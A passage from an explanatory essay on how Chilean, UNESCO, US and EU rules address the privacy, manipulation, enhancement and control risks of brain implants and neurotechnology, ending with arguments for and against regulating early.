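In 2021 Chile became the first country to protect brain activity in its constitution. *Neuroderechos protección por el uso de neurotecnologías* explains that the amendment requires science and technology to serve people and respect their lives and their physical and mental integrity. The amendment also calls for a law to regulate how technology is used on people, with special protection for brain activity and the information it yields. A more detailed bill on these kinds of rights, which lawyers often call "neurorights",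 entered Congress in 2020 and was still pending after the Supreme Court first ruled on the subject in August 2023.

The case began when Guido Girardi, a former senator, bought an Insight, a headset made by the American company Emotiv that records electrical activity from the scalp. According to *Girardi/Emotiv Inc* (2025), a summary from Mexico's Supreme Court (SCJN), Girardi used the free licence instead of the paid "PRO" one, so he could not export or import any record of his brain data. Emotiv still stored that data in its cloud.

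Chile's Supreme Court ruled for Girardi. El Comercio's *Cuando la tecnología se acerca a nuestros pensamientos* reports that the court ordered Emotiv to delete his data and told the authorities to assess the device and how the company handled data. The court did not ban the headset. La Ley al Día's *Protección de neuroderechos* (2023) quotes the judges as writing that the authorities must examine such technology before anyone sells or uses it in Chile.

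That principle could matter a great deal for implants, because it would make a company answer questions before it had thousands of dependent customers. The ruling was about a device that only reads brain activity. A company that secretly changed its users' wishes would surely violate their mental integrity, but the judges did not have to decide how anyone could prove it. Enforcement may also be difficult. As Cornejo-Plaza et al. (2024) note in their analysis of the ruling, Emotiv has its headquarters in San Francisco, and a Chilean court has much less control over what happens on foreign servers than over what shops in Santiago sell.

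Chile's new general data protection law, which would create an agency to enforce its rules, was due to take effect on December 1, 2026. In September the government proposed delaying it by a year, partly to give the agency time to prepare, according to Mondaq's *Government Submits Bill Postponing By One Year The Entry Into Force*. Legal 500's *Comisión de Constitución aprueba en general la postergación* (2026) reports that a Senate committee voted five to none in October to take up the proposal. The committee also heard a rival proposal to let people's new rights begin on time and delay only the agency's powers to inspect and punish. Under either plan, the agency could not punish a company before December 2027.

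### UNESCO's recommendation

UNESCO, the United Nations agency for education, science and culture, adopted a much broader recommendation on neurotechnology in November 2025. UNESCO has 194 member states, but UN News (2025) describes the recommendation as non-binding guidance on which countries can base their own policies. Inside Privacy's *UNESCO adopts first global framework on neurotechnology ethics* says it is also meant for companies and research organisations, and covers products from design to disposal.

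According to a summary by the British, Canadian and German commissions for UNESCO, governments should require explicit permission or another legal basis before anyone collects brain data, except in life-threatening emergencies. The same protection would cover other data that can reveal a mental state, such as eye movements and heart rate. This would prevent a company from avoiding the rules by guessing a person's mood with data from her glasses instead of an implant.

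The recommendation covers manipulation as well as privacy. It calls on governments to address nudging, marketing to people while they sleep, and systems that respond to a user's brain in a continuous loop. It also opposes using neurotechnology for social control or to make people conform, including in their political opinions, which is what Rafferty fears. A government that wanted to do this would probably ignore UNESCO. The rule may be more useful in a democracy, where opponents of a "loyalty check" for police officers could cite it before any officer had surgery.

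The recommendation does not forbid adults from enhancing themselves. It advises that laws on enhancement should not worsen inequality, lead to discrimination or compromise human dignity, and it opposes performance enhancement for healthy children. Its demand for fair access emphasises health. A government could follow that advice by giving every paralysed patient an implant, even if only the rich could buy one to improve their memory.

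Workers must be free to refuse neurotechnology and to stop using it at any time. This would protect an accountant whose boss told her to get an implant. It would help less if the boss instead hired applicants who had already bought their own, because he would not have forced anyone to get one.

### American and European rules

The United States has no comprehensive federal privacy law. Antonopoulos explains in *Neural data as the newest frontier in data privacy* that the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against unfair or deceptive handling of brain data, but only case by case. The FTC cannot directly regulate medical devices, which are the responsibility of the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). The FDA can therefore assess whether an implant is safe, and the FTC can investigate whether its maker lied about the data, but neither is responsible for considering what would happen if a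 tenth of all judges had one.

Some states have gone further on privacy. Mondaq's *You Read My Mind* reports that ten have drafted laws on neural data and four have passed them. HeadTopics' *Neurodatos* names Colorado, California, Montana and Connecticut as states that treat brain data as sensitive. Colorado was first, in 2024, but its definition covers only biological data used, or intended to be used, to identify a person. A company that already knows who its customers are and uses their brain signals only to learn what tempts them might argue that the definition does not apply.

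The European Union has no special category for brain data, but its AI Act bans AI systems that use subliminal or deliberately manipulative techniques to distort people's behaviour in ways likely to cause significant harm. The preamble mentions brain interfaces as one possible means. The ban is binding and covers what happened to Daniel, but he would have to discover what had happened before he could complain.

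### Which dangers the rules address

The table shows how far the Chilean, UNESCO and American rules cover five concerns.

| | Privacy | Manipulation | Enhancement | Fair access | Implants whose maker fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chile's amendment and ruling | Yes | Probably, as a breach of mental integrity | Left to later laws | No | No |
| UNESCO's recommendation | Yes, as advice | Yes, as advice | Advice against worsening inequality | Yes, as advice, especially for health | No specific right in the summary |
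| US state laws on neural data | Yes, with varying definitions | Only by limiting data | No | No | No |
| FTC powers | If a practice is unfair or deceptive | If a practice is unfair or deceptive | No | No | Perhaps, if the maker broke a promise |

Most of the binding rules concern privacy. They matter to the second step of the risk argument, where augmented people's actions turn against others, because a company that cannot see how its users react will find it harder to learn how to steer them. But privacy rules help only in cases like Daniel's. Tomasz favours the people he is linked to, and Priya campaigns for cheap electricity, even when their data is secure. A law could reasonably ban using implants to change people's political loyalties, but it would be tyrannical to ban loyalties like Tomasz's.

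Only UNESCO's advice on inequality and access addresses the first step, in which some people gain much greater power. Chile's courts and UNESCO's rule against social control could help with the third step, the loss of the means to check those people, provided that the courts stay independent. If implants altered the minds of judges and legislators, the law would depend on the people it was supposed to protect. No rule in the table deals directly with the last step, in which unaugmented people lose income and standing. Ordinary tax, employment and voting laws would have to address it.

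Patients already lack rights when a maker fails, as Leggett found when NeuroVista ran out of money. This also affects who controls the implant, because whoever buys a bankrupt manufacturer may gain the ability to send updates to the implants in its customers' brains. A government could require makers to set aside money for maintenance and let patients veto a transfer of control. If support cost $5,000 a year and a device lasted ten years, the maker would need $50,000 for each patient, which is between a fifth and a third of the price Paradromics has in mind. That would be a heavy burden on a young company and might mean that fewer patients received an implant.

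### The case for waiting

Laws passed too early can do harm, much of it to patients. The Transmitter's *Govern neurodata by how it’s used, not where it’s from* (2026) argues that rules should depend on what people do with brain data, because that would protect basic research. A rule that treated all brain recordings alike would burden a laboratory studying sleep as much as a company trying to influence voters.

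Another problem with early rules on enhancement is that nobody knows what enhancement will look like. Kevin Warwick's first implant, in 1998, worked as a door pass, and a law written in response might not have suited later devices. The line between treatment and enhancement is also hard to draw. Neuralink says its fastest cursor user beats most able-bodied people, so a ban on exceeding normal ability might force the company to slow down a paralysed person's cursor. A ban would also be unlikely to stop secret military programmes, as Vinge pointed out, or people who could afford surgery abroad, so it could create the small elite it was meant to prevent.

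Rafferty (2021), a journal version of the forum post without the estimates, gives the opposing case that the problem gets harder with time, because each country that falls to implant-backed dictatorship makes the rest more difficult to save. Even in a democracy, it would be much easier to restrict a product before millions of voters depended on it. The technology scholar David Collingridge described the general dilemma in 1980. While a technology is new, people can still control it but don't know what it will do, and by the time they know, it is too entrenched to change.

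Rafferty is not confident that laws would work. Treaties against land mines and chemical weapons offer some hope, but countries often abandon protections in a crisis. The 2020 post gives the example of bombing civilians, which governments condemned before the Second World War and then carried out on a vast scale during it. Encouraging good devices that only read the brain might satisfy consumers, or it might make them want more. Rafferty also considers using cyberattacks or a burst of electromagnetic energy to disable the implants a dictator uses to control people. Either could free them, but a burst that disabled every implant in a city would also disable the ones patients needed.

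There is a good case for waiting before imposing a general ban on enhancement, but only a weak one for delaying rules about who controls an implant. A patient with an implant for tremor already needs to know who can change its settings, whether she can refuse an update, and who will maintain it if the company closes. Lawmakers can settle those questions without predicting whether implants will greatly increase people's intelligence.

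Legislators could wait for evidence before limiting enhancement itself, as long as they decide in advance what evidence would make them act. They might order a review once people with implants clearly outperformed people using the same AI on a screen, in any job that gives them power over others. If this advantage grew over several years, legislators would still have time to write the rules while most voters, judges and police officers had no implant, but the review would come too late if the advantage grew from slight to overwhelming within a few months.
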